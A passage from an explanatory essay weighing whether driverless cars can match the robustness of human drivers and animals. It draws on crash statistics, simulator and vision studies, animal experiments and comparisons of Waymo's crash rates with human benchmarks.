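Vance contrasts average and worst-case performance, but a death rate per mile is itself an average, like the failure rate F. Still, a low enough average limits how badly people can do in rare situations taken together. In the earlier example, 10,000 kinds of odd scene each turned up once in ten million miles. If people always crashed in just 33 of those kinds, that would account for the entire rate of police-reported crashes. So if real rare situations resemble the example, people must usually get through the other kinds without a crash.

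This is good statistical support for the first half of premise 3, though the number of kinds is invented. The same limit would apply to a driverless fleet with an equally low crash rate. The support also covers only crashes, so it leaves out a driver who blocks a fire engine without crashing.

### Who is in the average

The national rates combine very different drivers. NHTSA links 30 percent of the deaths in 2024 to crashes in which a driver had a blood alcohol level of at least 0.08 grams per deciliter, and 29 percent to speeding. Many crashes involve both, so the two shares can't be added. Leaving out the alcohol-related deaths lowers the rate from 1.19 to 0.83 deaths per 100 million miles. If drunk drivers account for few of the miles, sober drivers have about one death per 120 million miles, compared with about one per 84 million for all drivers.

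Distraction is harder to count. Police reports link it to only about 3,200 deaths a year, but researchers who put cameras in cars find far more of it. In 2016 Thomas Dingus and colleagues at Virginia Tech analyzed 905 crashes from a study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,500 volunteers. The drivers were visibly distracted just over half the time, and distraction roughly doubled their risk of crashing compared with alert, attentive and sober driving.

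Driver safety also varies with occupation and vehicle. Among drivers involved in fatal crashes in 2024, 25 percent of those in passenger cars were over the alcohol limit, compared with 4 percent of those in large trucks. There were 28 rider deaths per 100 million miles on motorcycles, compared with 0.63 occupant deaths in pickups, vans and SUVs.

The right human driver to compare against depends on the question. If the question is how driverless taxis affect public safety, the comparison is with whoever would otherwise have driven. That may be a professional taxi driver, who, as one commenter on Vance's post pointed out, probably isn't drunk. Premise 3 is about what people are capable of, so a sober driver who is watching the road is a better comparison.

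### What people do when surprised

Even sober, attentive drivers can fail when another car does something unexpected. In *Looking for an out*, Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025) put 64 people in a driving simulator at the University of Leeds, where an oncoming car suddenly steered into their lane. The time left before a collision was the same for everyone, but the car's path varied. When it cut across at a sharp angle, leaving space on the far side, 90.5 percent of participants avoided it. When it came only partly into the lane, leaving space near the shoulder, 95.2 percent avoided it. When it headed straight at the participant, with no clear way around it, only 3 of 22 people (13.6 percent) avoided it.

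Participants typically braked or steered 3.5 to 4.5 seconds after the oncoming car began to swerve. That is much longer than the 1.5 seconds Marc Green gave for surprise intrusions in an influential review in 2000. The participants seem to have been waiting to see what the other car would do. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) describes the same pattern as stimulus, wait, response, and criticizes earlier research for applying general reaction times to different kinds of conflict. Waiting is often sensible, because an oncoming driver may return to the correct lane, and a driver who has already swerved could then hit them.

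*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) presents a computer model of a driver meant to explain these failures. The model predicts several paths that another vehicle might take, favoring those that follow the rules of the road. It keeps a running total of how badly its current plan fits what is happening. When the total reaches a threshold, it looks for a new plan but considers only a limited number. In one simulated run, the car ahead braked suddenly. The model took 0.6 seconds to perceive this, another 0.6 to reach the threshold, and 0.2 to move its foot to the brake. At the model's speed of 15 meters per second, a car covers 21 meters in those 1.4 seconds.

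When the oncoming car headed straight at it, the model crashed in 82 percent of runs, close to the human rate. Letting the model evaluate ten times as many plans reduced its crash rate to 52 percent. Limited planning under time pressure therefore explains some of the crashes, and uncertainty about the other car's path explains much of the rest.

Schumann and colleagues then tested the model, without readjusting it, against a Canadian simulator study in which a car turned right on red into the path of drivers who had a green light. When the car started from a standstill, most drivers avoided it. When it came around the corner without stopping, many drivers hit it, and about 10 percent did so without any noticeable reaction. The model's results were similar. When the team removed the model's assumption that other drivers follow the rules, it avoided nearly all of these crashes but became unrealistically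 cautious in normal traffic. So the trust that lets people drive efficiently also makes them slow to react when someone breaks the rules. Four of the modeling study's seven authors work at Waymo, and a good fit doesn't prove that the brain works this way. But correctly predicting what drivers do in a new situation is a fairly demanding test.

The Canadian participants faced the conflict three times, and their response times and collision rates changed significantly with repetition. Schumann and colleagues took this as a sign that the drivers had begun to anticipate the conflict, so they used only each driver's first response. If they were right, the drivers adjusted after one or two examples, although people in a simulator may be unusually alert for a repeat.

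### The attentive reference driver

Developers of automated systems want to compare them with a sober, attentive human driver. Waymo calls its standard NIEON, for a driver who is non-impaired with eyes on the conflict. Its response time is based on human drivers who were looking at the road when a conflict began. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), the response time is shorter when the surprising event unfolds more quickly. Waymo can make the standard stricter by shortening the response time, which is roughly like choosing a faster percentile of human drivers.

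Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, applied this standard to reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. They focused on 16 conflicts in which the simulated Waymo car had to respond urgently to another road user's unexpected action. NIEON avoided 10 of the 16 collisions and made five others less severe, while Waymo's system avoided 12. They estimated that NIEON reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 percent and Waymo's system by 93 percent.

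The two systems differ by only two crashes in simulations that Waymo ran itself. For premise 3, it is more interesting that an ordinary driver with constant attention could have avoided 10 of the 16 fatal crashes, though Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that no such driver exists. NIEON also entered each conflict at the Waymo car's speed and position, so it benefited from any caution the car had shown beforehand.

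Regulators use similar standards. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, examined two models of a "competent and careful" driver in a United Nations regulation on automated driving. Scanlon and colleagues criticize models with fixed response times, such as those in regulations for automated lane keeping, because people's responses depend heavily on the situation.

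All of these experiments test emergencies that are sudden but easy to understand, such as a car running a red light. Skeptics such as Marcus and Mitchell have in mind situations like a parade or a ball rolling into the road, where the driver often has several seconds to think but has to work out what is going on. A driver could handle one kind of situation well and still be poor at the other. Researchers have measured human performance much more thoroughly in sudden emergencies than in strange scenes, perhaps because few strange scenes end in a crash.

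### Twenty hours of practice

Premise 3 is also about learning. In a 2022 position paper, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, asked how an adolescent can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice when machines need far more. If one counts only time spent driving, Waymo's motion-forecasting models, described earlier, trained on about 447,000 hours, roughly 22,000 times as much as the adolescent.

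But a 16-year-old has also been awake for about 85,000 hours, and has spent them learning how objects move, how people behave and what is dangerous. Many of those hours were in or near traffic, as a passenger, pedestrian or cyclist. If all waking hours count, Waymo's models had only about five times as much experience as the teenager. Neither ratio is a fair measure, because the models started from nothing and received a simplified description of each scene, while most of a teenager's waking life has little to do with roads. Still, the size of the supposed gap depends heavily on when one starts counting. LeCun himself gave a similar explanation, that people learn a general model of the world, largely by observation, and apply it when they learn to drive.

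Some machines now learn in a similar order. Rowe and colleagues took a vision-language model that had already learned from a great many images and texts, and trained it on 83 hours of Japanese driving. Its good score on Waymo's American scenes weakens the claim that machines need hundreds of thousands of hours of driving data, though it doesn't show that the model could drive a car.

Twenty hours also doesn't produce a good driver. Many American states require about 50 hours of supervised practice before a teenager can drive alone, and crash rates remain high for years afterwards. Brian Tefft of the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety calculated the following rates of involvement in police-reported crashes for 2014 and 2015:

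| Driver's age | Crashes per 100 million miles | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|
| 16–17 | 1,432 | 70,000 |
| 18–19 | 730 | 137,000 |
| 20–24 | 572 | 175,000 |
| 30–39 | 328 | 305,000 |
| 60–69 | 241 | 415,000 |
| 80 and over | 432 | 231,000 |

The youngest drivers crashed more than four times as often per mile as those in their thirties. Part of the difference is due to age, since teenagers take more risks, but month-by-month data indicate that experience matters too. Robert Foss and colleagues found in North Carolina in 2011 that teenagers were about 50 percent more likely to crash in their first month of driving alone than after a year, and nearly twice as likely as after two years. Teenagers mature too little in a year for that to explain much of the drop.

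Teenagers seem to be better drivers when supervised than they are on their own. In 2018 Pnina Gershon and colleagues reported on 90 Virginia teenagers whose cars carried cameras and sensors. Their rate of crashes and near misses was eight times higher in the first three months with a license than in the last three months with a learner's permit, when an adult had to sit beside them. The adults had presumably been spotting hazards and preventing mistakes. So a teenager with 20 hours of practice can drive adequately with an experienced person in the car, but takes years to reach the reliability that Vance described.

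Even so, one crash per 70,000 miles, or about one every six or seven years at average mileage, is impressive for someone with so little practice. It is strong evidence that people transfer a great deal of knowledge to driving from the rest of their lives.

### Human and machine vision

Scientists have directly compared how well people and neural networks recognize objects in bad conditions, which is one part of driving. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed people and three well-known networks the same pictures of ordinary things such as cars, dogs and bicycles, distorted in twelve ways. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of 16 categories. They did better than the networks on nearly all of the distortions.

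The team then trained networks on distorted pictures. The networks became better than people at the exact distortion they had trained on, but hardly improved on others. For example, training on pictures with scattered black and white pixels didn't help with another kind of random noise, although the two look much alike to a person. This laboratory result closely matches the skeptics' claim that learned systems fail on cases slightly different from their training data.

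This seemed to be partly because the networks relied on texture. In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues made pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Counting only answers that matched the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96 percent of the time, and a standard network 22 percent.

The gap has since narrowed. In 2021 Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures. The best models beat people on most of the sets, and the largest gains came from training on far more images. In 2023 a Google network with 22 billion parameters, trained on about four billion images, identified objects by shape 87 percent of the time. A year later, Priyank Jaini, Kevin Clark and Geirhos reported 99 percent for an image generator they turned into a classifier.

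These results count against the stronger reading of premise 2. More data of the right kind produced robustness that many people had thought would require a different kind of system. However, very large image collections probably contain many blurred, noisy and hand-drawn pictures, so some of the distortions may no longer be new to these networks. The 2021 study found that models and people still made mistakes on different pictures. A car that recognizes as many objects as a person may therefore miss some that any person would see.

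People still outperformed models on a harder test in 2025. Ben Lonnqvist and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL reduced pictures of objects to small pieces of their outlines. Fifty people recognized most of the objects even when few pieces remained, while most of the more than 1,000 models tested did little better than guessing. Only models trained on around five billion images came close to people.

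Children don't seem to need nearly that much. In 2023, Lukas Huber, Geirhos and Felix Wichmann tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 and found that even the four- to six-year-olds recognized distorted pictures better than networks trained on the standard set of 1.3 million images. The team estimated that the children had reached this level with little visual experience compared with the networks that matched them. Some of that advantage may be inborn, a result of evolution rather than the children's own experience.

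Recognition is only part of driving, though. Even when given exact object positions, PlanT 2.0 failed to stop for blocked roads in Fail2Drive. The recognition experiments also give people only a fraction of a second to look, which favors the machines if a real driver would have time to look again.

### What people rely on

A driver who sees something strange ahead can slow down before working out what it is. One commenter on Vance's post described doing this just in case. Slowing down gives the driver more time to look and makes any collision less severe, but it doesn't always help. When Schumann and colleagues removed the delay before their model changed plans, it often braked to a stop in front of an oncoming car that was only partly in its lane. Once stopped, it couldn't move aside, and the car hit it. In most strange scenes, however, nothing is approaching that fast, and slowing down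 has little downside and works for a very wide range of hazards.

People also read each other's intentions and signal their own. *Explaining human interactions on the road* argues that road users use all their ordinary abilities to communicate and interact, and that traffic models need many psychological mechanisms to reproduce this. A driver can meet a pedestrian's eye, flash the headlights or edge forward to see whether another car gives way. These actions give the driver information that watching alone would not. In the simulator experiments, the other car followed a fixed path, so participants couldn't use these abilities.

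The same social understanding lets people follow improvised instructions. If a construction worker waves a car onto the wrong side of the road, the driver understands that the worker's signal temporarily overrides the lane markings. If a stranger runs towards the car waving both arms, the driver can understand the gesture without having learned a rule for it. Drivers rely heavily on knowledge from outside driving in these cases, as they do when they steer around a mattress on the freeway because it is too big to drive over. None of this requires exceptional driving skill, which may be why even new drivers can do it.

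But people apply this knowledge unreliably. They may be drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and they sometimes take risks they understand, such as driving into floodwater or passing a stopped school bus. They do worst when they have only a few seconds to react and no clear way out, or when another driver breaks a rule that almost everyone follows.

Different human drivers can also fail in the same way. In the Leeds simulator, 19 of the 22 people who met the car heading straight at them crashed. A company that finds such a failure in its cars can try to repair the whole fleet with one software update. Road designers and carmakers can make some human mistakes less likely or less harmful, but every new driver has to learn to drive from the beginning.

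## What animals show about robustness

Premise 3 is about animals as well as people. The claim is that even simple animals keep functioning when their surroundings or their own bodies change, with little or no practice. Part of driving requires this ability, because a car has to move through cluttered and changing spaces without hitting anything. But driving also involves written laws and conventions about who goes first, which have no close equivalent in animal life. Animal experiments are therefore mainly relevant to the physical side of driving.

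### Insects in unfamiliar conditions

A bumblebee's brain has around a million neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. In 2020 Sridhar Ravi and colleagues trained bumblebees to fly along a tunnel, which they sometimes blocked with a wall that had one gap. The bees flew from side to side in front of the gap before going through, and turned partly or fully sideways if it was narrow. How long they looked and how far they turned depended on the width of the gap relative to each bee's wingspan. A driver who slows down to judge whether the car will fit between two parked trucks does something similar.

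Desert ants can cope with a change in the length of their legs. In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf let ants walk 10 meters from their nest to some food, then glued stilts to some ants' legs and shortened the legs of others. On the way home, the ants on stilts walked about 15 meters before they started searching for the nest, and the ants with short legs walked less than 6. The ants apparently measure distance by something like counting steps, and each step now covered a different distance than it had on the way out. On the next trip they walked both ways on the altered legs, and both groups got the distance about right. They probably didn't have to relearn anything, because a step count works for any leg length that stays the same in both directions.

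Silk moths show that a fixed routine can be robust. The male walks only when it smells a female, and then it surges, zigzags and loops in a set order. According to *Identification of Exploration and Exploitation Balance in the Silkmoth Olfactory Search Behavior*, insects search very well for the source of a scent even though turbulent air breaks it into scattered traces. In 2013 Noriyasu Ando, Shuhei Emoto and Ryohei Kanzaki had a silk moth steer a small wheeled robot by walking. When they made the robot pull to one side, the moth turned the other way and still reached the scent. A moth steers by what it smells and sees at each moment, so it can correct an error without knowing the cause. Driving networks trained only by imitation often can't correct their errors once they are out of position.

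These animals cope with new conditions after little or no training, which supports premise 3. But the new conditions didn't change the basic problem each animal was solving, which its species has faced for millions of years.

### Rats and goldfish that drive

In *Enriched environment exposure accelerates rodent driving skills* (2020), Crawford, Knouse and colleagues taught rats a less natural task: driving a car made from a clear plastic food container and a robot kit. The rat stood on a metal floor and gripped one of three copper bars, which completed an electrical circuit and sent the car left, right or straight ahead. It earned a piece of Froot Loops cereal as a reward. The rats practiced for a total of two hours, in three five-minute sessions a week for eight weeks, and the researchers varied where the food was placed and where the car started.

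The study mainly compared five rats that lived together in a large cage full of objects with six that lived in pairs in standard cages. The rats from the large cage learned to drive better, but it is unclear how much better. The study's abstract calls their learning "more robust", while Kelly Lambert, whose laboratory ran the project, said the other rats "failed their driving test", according to Snopes' *Here’s How Researchers Trained Lab Rats To Drive Tiny Cars* (2022). The groups were small, and the rats in the large cage also had more company. Still, the result fits LeCun's view that teenagers learn to drive quickly because of what they have already learned elsewhere.

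The rats' driving was very simple. According to Snopes, their longest drive was 110 centimeters, after about a month of training. Scientific American's *Teaching Rats to Drive* notes that they drove in a controlled setting, not in Manhattan traffic. Nothing else moved in the arena, and a rat that made a mistake only missed a piece of cereal.

Givon, Samina and colleagues (2022), in *From fish out of water to new insights on navigation mechanisms*, put a goldfish in a water tank on wheels and tracked it with a camera. When the fish was close to a wall of the tank and facing outward, the vehicle moved in that direction. Six goldfish learned to drive to a pink board on the wall of a three-by-four-meter room, although the water and the tank distorted their view.

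Givon and colleagues then changed the task to find out what the fish had learned. Two fish started from new positions and took equally direct routes, so they had not just memorized a series of movements. In another test, the fish ignored boards of other colors. When the team moved the pink board to the opposite wall, a fish first drove back to the old location several times, but by the third trial it went straight to the new one.

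In this experiment, the fish didn't have to avoid collisions, because a lidar sensor measured the distance to the walls and the computer blocked any movement that would have brought the vehicle within 20 centimeters of an obstacle. The steering was also easy to learn in one respect, because swimming towards the board moved the vehicle towards it.

Liu, Givon and colleagues (2025), in *Whole Body Motor Adaptation in Goldfish Using Fish Operated Vehicle*, removed that advantage by making the vehicle move 45 degrees to the right of where the fish was facing. Twelve fish first trained with normal steering. Eight learned it well enough to continue, typically after 24 sessions of six trials, while three died and one never reached the required standard. Over 15 sessions with the rotated steering, the typical error in direction fell from 11 degrees to almost zero, and successes rose from 1.9 to 3.4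 out of six. When the team restored normal steering, the fish at first erred in the opposite direction, a sign that they had learned to expect the rotation. Three other fish faced a 90-degree rotation, and their error fell from 57 to 7 degrees, but they reached the target in only 1.3 trials out of six.

A goldfish can transfer its sense of direction to a vehicle on land and adjust when the controls change, but it did so slowly and unreliably. The trained fish still failed in nearly half their trials in an empty room, and they didn't clearly learn the 45-degree rotation faster the second time. A short computer program could steer the same vehicle to a pink board more reliably. The experiments show that animals can learn to control an unfamiliar body, but they don't test whether animals can handle traffic, where other vehicles move quickly and a single mistake can be fatal.

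### How much is inborn

The rats and goldfish had little practice at driving, but they didn't start from nothing. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (Zador, 2019) argues that most animal behavior is inborn and not the product of a clever learning method. Colts walk within hours of birth, and spiders can hunt as soon as they hatch. Closely related species of deer mice dig different kinds of burrow, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of the other species still digs the kind its biological parents dug.

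Zador imagines two competing species that end up equally capable. One performs at 98 percent of its adult ability at birth, while the other starts at 50 percent and needs a month to learn the rest. The first will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive and they can breed sooner. Learning is useful when conditions differ from place to place or change too quickly for inborn behavior to keep up. For example, a fruit-eating animal may inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

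Inborn structure also makes learning faster. Rats have brain cells that respond to particular places, and these cells form a map when young rats first explore outside the nest. Rats are born with the tendency to make such maps but learn what each map contains. A driving rat could presumably use this system from the start, so it mainly had to learn what the copper bars did.

Genes can't specify a large brain connection by connection. Zador estimates that listing the 10¹⁴ connections in a human brain would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome's three billion letters can hold about 6 × 10⁹ bits, about 600,000 times too few. Genes must therefore encode general rules for wiring a brain. Zador calls this limit the "genomic bottleneck" and suggests that it favors rules that work in many situations. This is plausible, but he doesn't test it.

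### Does evolution count as learning from data?

Zador treats evolution as an outer loop of learning that runs over generations, and each animal's own learning as an inner loop. The feedback in the outer loop is the number of offspring. On this view, training a neural network from scratch corresponds to both loops together, so comparing the network with a young animal leaves out most of the animal's training.

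If evolution counts as learning from data, animals are evidence that such a process can produce robustness. Evolution keeps what worked, without any understanding of physics or predators. This counts against the stronger reading of premise 2, that no amount of data would be enough. It also makes premise 3 misleading, because animals have had data from what Zador calls "quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years". Adapting to many dangers required enormous numbers of animals to die. Computers can run through experience much faster, as Gigaflow's training showed, but nobody knows how much simulated experience would be equivalent to evolution's.

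Natural selection is also unreliable for rare events. Suppose an inborn response raises an animal's chance of surviving to breed by a fraction s. A standard result in population genetics is that luck outweighs selection when s is much smaller than 1/(2N), where N is roughly the number of breeding animals. With N = 10,000, the threshold is one life saved in 20,000, so selection can't reliably preserve a response that saves one animal in a million. This resembles Mobileye's argument that noise hides the signal from rare cases. An animal that survives a very rare danger has probably used something it learned, or an inborn response that works against many dangers. Mice, for instance, react defensively to any dark shape that grows quickly overhead.

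There are also good reasons not to count evolution as learning from data. The genome holds no record of any scene, and very little information passes from one generation to the next. Yet an animal starts life with a brain already organized for seeing, moving and finding its way. On this reading, animals are evidence for built-in structure, and engineers should design more of it into their networks instead of only collecting more driving data. Zador cites the success of convolutional networks, which are built on the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in an image and so have much less to learn.

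The two readings disagree about how animals got their abilities, but in both, the animal's own experience explains only a small part. Neither implies that engineers have to write the structure by hand, since a vision-language model already has a lot of structure, most of it learned, before it is trained to drive. The question of whether to count ancestors' experience is similar to Chollet's question of whether to count the developers' experience as part of a system. If we count what a rat's ancestors went through, we should also count what a car gets from its engineers and its earlier training.

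### Hazards their ancestors never met

If evolution supplied much of animals' robustness, we would expect them to do badly with dangers that are new to their species, such as cars. In 2020 Clara Grilo and colleagues estimated that European roads may kill 194 million birds and 29 million mammals a year. In 2014 Scott Loss, Tom Will and Peter Marra estimated that between 89 and 340 million birds are killed on American roads each year. Americans drove about three trillion miles a year at the time, so an average driver would kill a bird every one to three years. We can't calculate a failure rate from these totals, because nobody knows how many times animals cross roads safely.

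In 2015 Travis DeVault and colleagues showed captive cowbirds videos of a vehicle approaching at different speeds. The birds took off when the vehicle appeared to be a certain distance away, regardless of its speed. This rule would work against most predators, but the birds generally left too late when the vehicle was going faster than about 120 kilometers per hour.

Biologists call this kind of failure an evolutionary trap, in which a response that used to help an animal becomes harmful because its surroundings have changed. Mayflies find water by the polarized light it reflects. In 1998 György Kriska, Gábor Horváth and Sándor Andrikovics reported that mayflies lay their eggs on dry asphalt roads, which can polarize light even more strongly than water, and the eggs die there. This closely resembles shortcut learning in a neural network. The mayfly relies on a cue that nearly always came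 from water in the past but can also come from asphalt. The failure is also reproducible, since other mayflies of the same species make the same mistake on the same road.

Animals adjust to traffic to some extent. Pierre Legagneux and Simon Ducatez found in 2013 that European birds took off earlier on roads with higher speed limits, but the speed of the particular car made no difference. The birds had apparently adapted to the usual traffic speed on each road, so an unusually fast car could still hit them. In Nebraska, Charles Brown and Mary Bomberger Brown counted fewer and fewer cliff swallows killed by cars over 30 years, even though the population grew. The dead birds had longer wings than the rest, which suggests that traffic was removing less agile birds from the population, though the swallows may also have learned to avoid cars.

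How well an animal copes also depends on its species. *Illuminating the Shadows of Neuroscience* (Lambert, 2025) contrasts crows and their relatives, which rival primates at solving problems, with koalas, which live on poisonous eucalyptus leaves and are extremely inflexible. The standard "as robust as an animal" therefore depends on which animal is meant. Marcus's complaint about machine learning also applies to much animal behavior, because its success depends on how closely new conditions resemble those in which the species evolved.

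### The horse as a model

People have relied on the robustness of horses in traffic for centuries. In *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction*, Flemisch, Adams and colleagues (2003) proposed the horse as a model for automated vehicles. They describe a cyclist in a crowded park who is late for an appointment and has to stop to look at the map. A rider on a horse can read the map while moving, because the horse avoids trees and people by itself. The rider can loosen the reins to leave the details to the horse or tighten them to take closer control, and feels what the horse is doing through the reins and saddle. If the horse is unsure where to go, it slows down and the rider can step in.

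Flemisch and colleagues concluded that designers should focus on a limited range of behaviors that matter for immediate safety, instead of pursuing humanlike intelligence. A horse is good at staying upright on rough ground and not running into things, but it doesn't know where its rider wants to go, what a one-way sign means or who has right of way. IO+'s *The horse teaches its successor to drive itself* notes that a horse can get through a busy street safely on its own, yet carriages still have coachmen. The Vienna Convention, an international treaty on road traffic, requires drivers to be able to guide their animals at all times. A driverless taxi has to do the work of both the horse and the coachman, so the horse's robustness is only part of what it needs.

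IO+ also claims that a horse will never run into a tree, but Flemisch and colleagues warn that horses "are not perfect" and need watching even on routine rides. An unfamiliar object, even an empty sack, can make a horse bolt, so trainers gradually expose young horses to sacks and other unusual things until the horses learn to ignore them.

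## Crash rates of driverless cars compared with human drivers

Crash rates measure only part of how robust driverless cars are, but there is much better data on them. Waymo publishes how far its cars drive without a human driver, and companies have to report crashes of their automated cars to NHTSA, so researchers can compare Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers. Waymo's rate is much lower, but how much lower depends on the kind of crash and on which human drivers it is compared with.

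### Waymo's own figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 92.1 million rider-only miles in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. Waymo gives these crash rates for all 271.3 million miles:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
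|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Over that distance, Waymo's cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 58 at the benchmark rate. For crashes with any injury, the numbers are about 183 for Waymo's cars and about 1,020 for human drivers. The counts include crashes that were entirely someone else's fault.

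The percentages barely changed as the fleet grew. At the end of 2025, after 170.7 million miles, Waymo reported 82 percent fewer injury crashes and 92 percent fewer serious ones. Those figures also imply about three serious crashes, so the count apparently didn't rise over the 100 million miles since the earlier figures. The count may still rise, because Waymo uses police reports to identify serious crashes and marks a crash as "unknown" until it has the report.

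Waymo also breaks down the injury crashes by type:

| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
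| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Almost half of the injury crashes that Waymo avoided were at intersections. Front-to-rear crashes fell the least and make up almost half of the injury crashes that remain. In most of these, another driver hit the Waymo from behind, which a careful driver can do little to prevent.

### How the human benchmark is built

To estimate the human crash rate, Waymo's researchers use state records of police-reported crashes and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where its cars operate. They include only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. They count each vehicle in a crash separately. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A fleet's crash rate is calculated like a single driver's, from its own crashes and miles, so it should be compared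 with the rate per driver. Nationally, there were 3.3 vehicles in crashes per million miles in 2022, compared with 1.9 crashes. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a human baseline of about 2.1 crashes per million miles, counting each collision once. Comparing a fleet with that baseline would make people look almost twice as safe as they are.

NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so the human benchmark counts every 68 recorded crashes as 100. This correction raises the human injury rate by 47 percent. Without it, Waymo's injury rate would be 74 percent below the human rate instead of 82 percent. The airbag and serious-injury benchmarks don't include this correction.

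The other adjustment is for location. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the outer districts. If a quarter of their driving is downtown, their average is three. If Waymo drives 80 percent of its miles downtown, human drivers with the same mix would average 5.2. Waymo's researchers do this calculation with small map cells, weighting the human crash rate in each cell by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. They can't do the same for time of day, because nobody publishes human mileage by the hour. Driving late at night is riskier, so a fleet that operates late would face harder conditions than its benchmark reflects.

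Counting a crash only if something touched the Waymo car could favor Waymo. The rule exists because police databases also leave out vehicles that nothing touched. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a crash from October 2025 in which a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right lane. Two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around it collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Nothing touched the Waymo, so this crash wouldn't have counted even on a city street. The same rule applies to human drivers, but it hides more harm involving driverless cars if they stop in awkward places more often than people do.

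### The insurance institute's count

In January 2026, Zipper argued in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the question was open. Much of the published evidence at the time came from Waymo and its partners. That July, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by auto insurers, released a study using a different method.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, began with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with NHTSA for July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then excluded about a quarter of these because they happened off public roads, a person was driving, or they weren't really crashes, as when a parking gate came down on a car. Many of the remaining 736 were trivial, so all three researchers used the companies' written descriptions to judge whether a reasonable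 person would have reported each crash to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved a driverless Waymo.

To account for underreporting, Waymo's researchers add estimated unreported crashes to the human total, while Teoh and colleagues remove Waymo crashes that a person probably wouldn't have reported. Teoh and colleagues' judgments were subjective, but they broadly matched police involvement. The filings mentioned police involvement in 68 percent of the crashes they judged a person would have reported and 16 percent of those they judged a person wouldn't have.

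The 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million, excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 60 to 75 percent. Its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, based on 14 crashes. Only its rate of bicycle crashes was higher than the human rate, by 19 percent, but that is based on three crashes, and the interval runs from 62 percent lower to almost four times higher. Waymo's later figures are much more informative. They show nine injury crashes with cyclists where human drivers would have had 65.

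The analysis was independent, but Waymo wrote the crash descriptions and supplied the mileage. Insurance claims are harder for a company to influence because other people file them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) summarizes a study of claims that Waymo conducted with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Over 25.3 million miles, other parties made nine claims against Waymo for property damage and two for injuries, which was 88 and 92 percent fewer than for human-driven cars in the same regions. The reductions were still 86 and 90 percent against the newest human-driven cars, which have more safety equipment, so the age of the cars doesn't explain most of Waymo's advantage.

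### Why the city results differ

The two sets of results agree fairly well in Phoenix and Los Angeles but not in San Francisco or Austin. All rates in this table are per million miles:

| City | IIHS: Waymo, police-reportable | IIHS: people | Difference | Waymo's data: Waymo, any injury | Waymo's data: people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
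| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |

Waymo had driven 555,000 driverless miles in Austin by the end of 2024 and had two police-reportable crashes there. At the human crash rate, the expected number was 1.9. Two crashes are too few for the 4 percent difference that IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports to be a meaningful measure of safety. Waymo's own figure for Austin is based on 21 million miles.

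In San Francisco, part of the gap comes from which crashes are counted. Teoh and colleagues' 35 percent is for crashes of all severities. For injury crashes alone, their rates for the area are 0.31 for Waymo and 1.27 for human drivers, a reduction of about 75 percent, though this is based on only five Waymo crashes. More than half of the recorded human crashes there involved an injury, compared with 43 percent in Los Angeles, where the same state reporting threshold applies. This suggests that a smaller share of minor crashes is recorded around San Francisco, which would make the human crash rate there look lower than it is.

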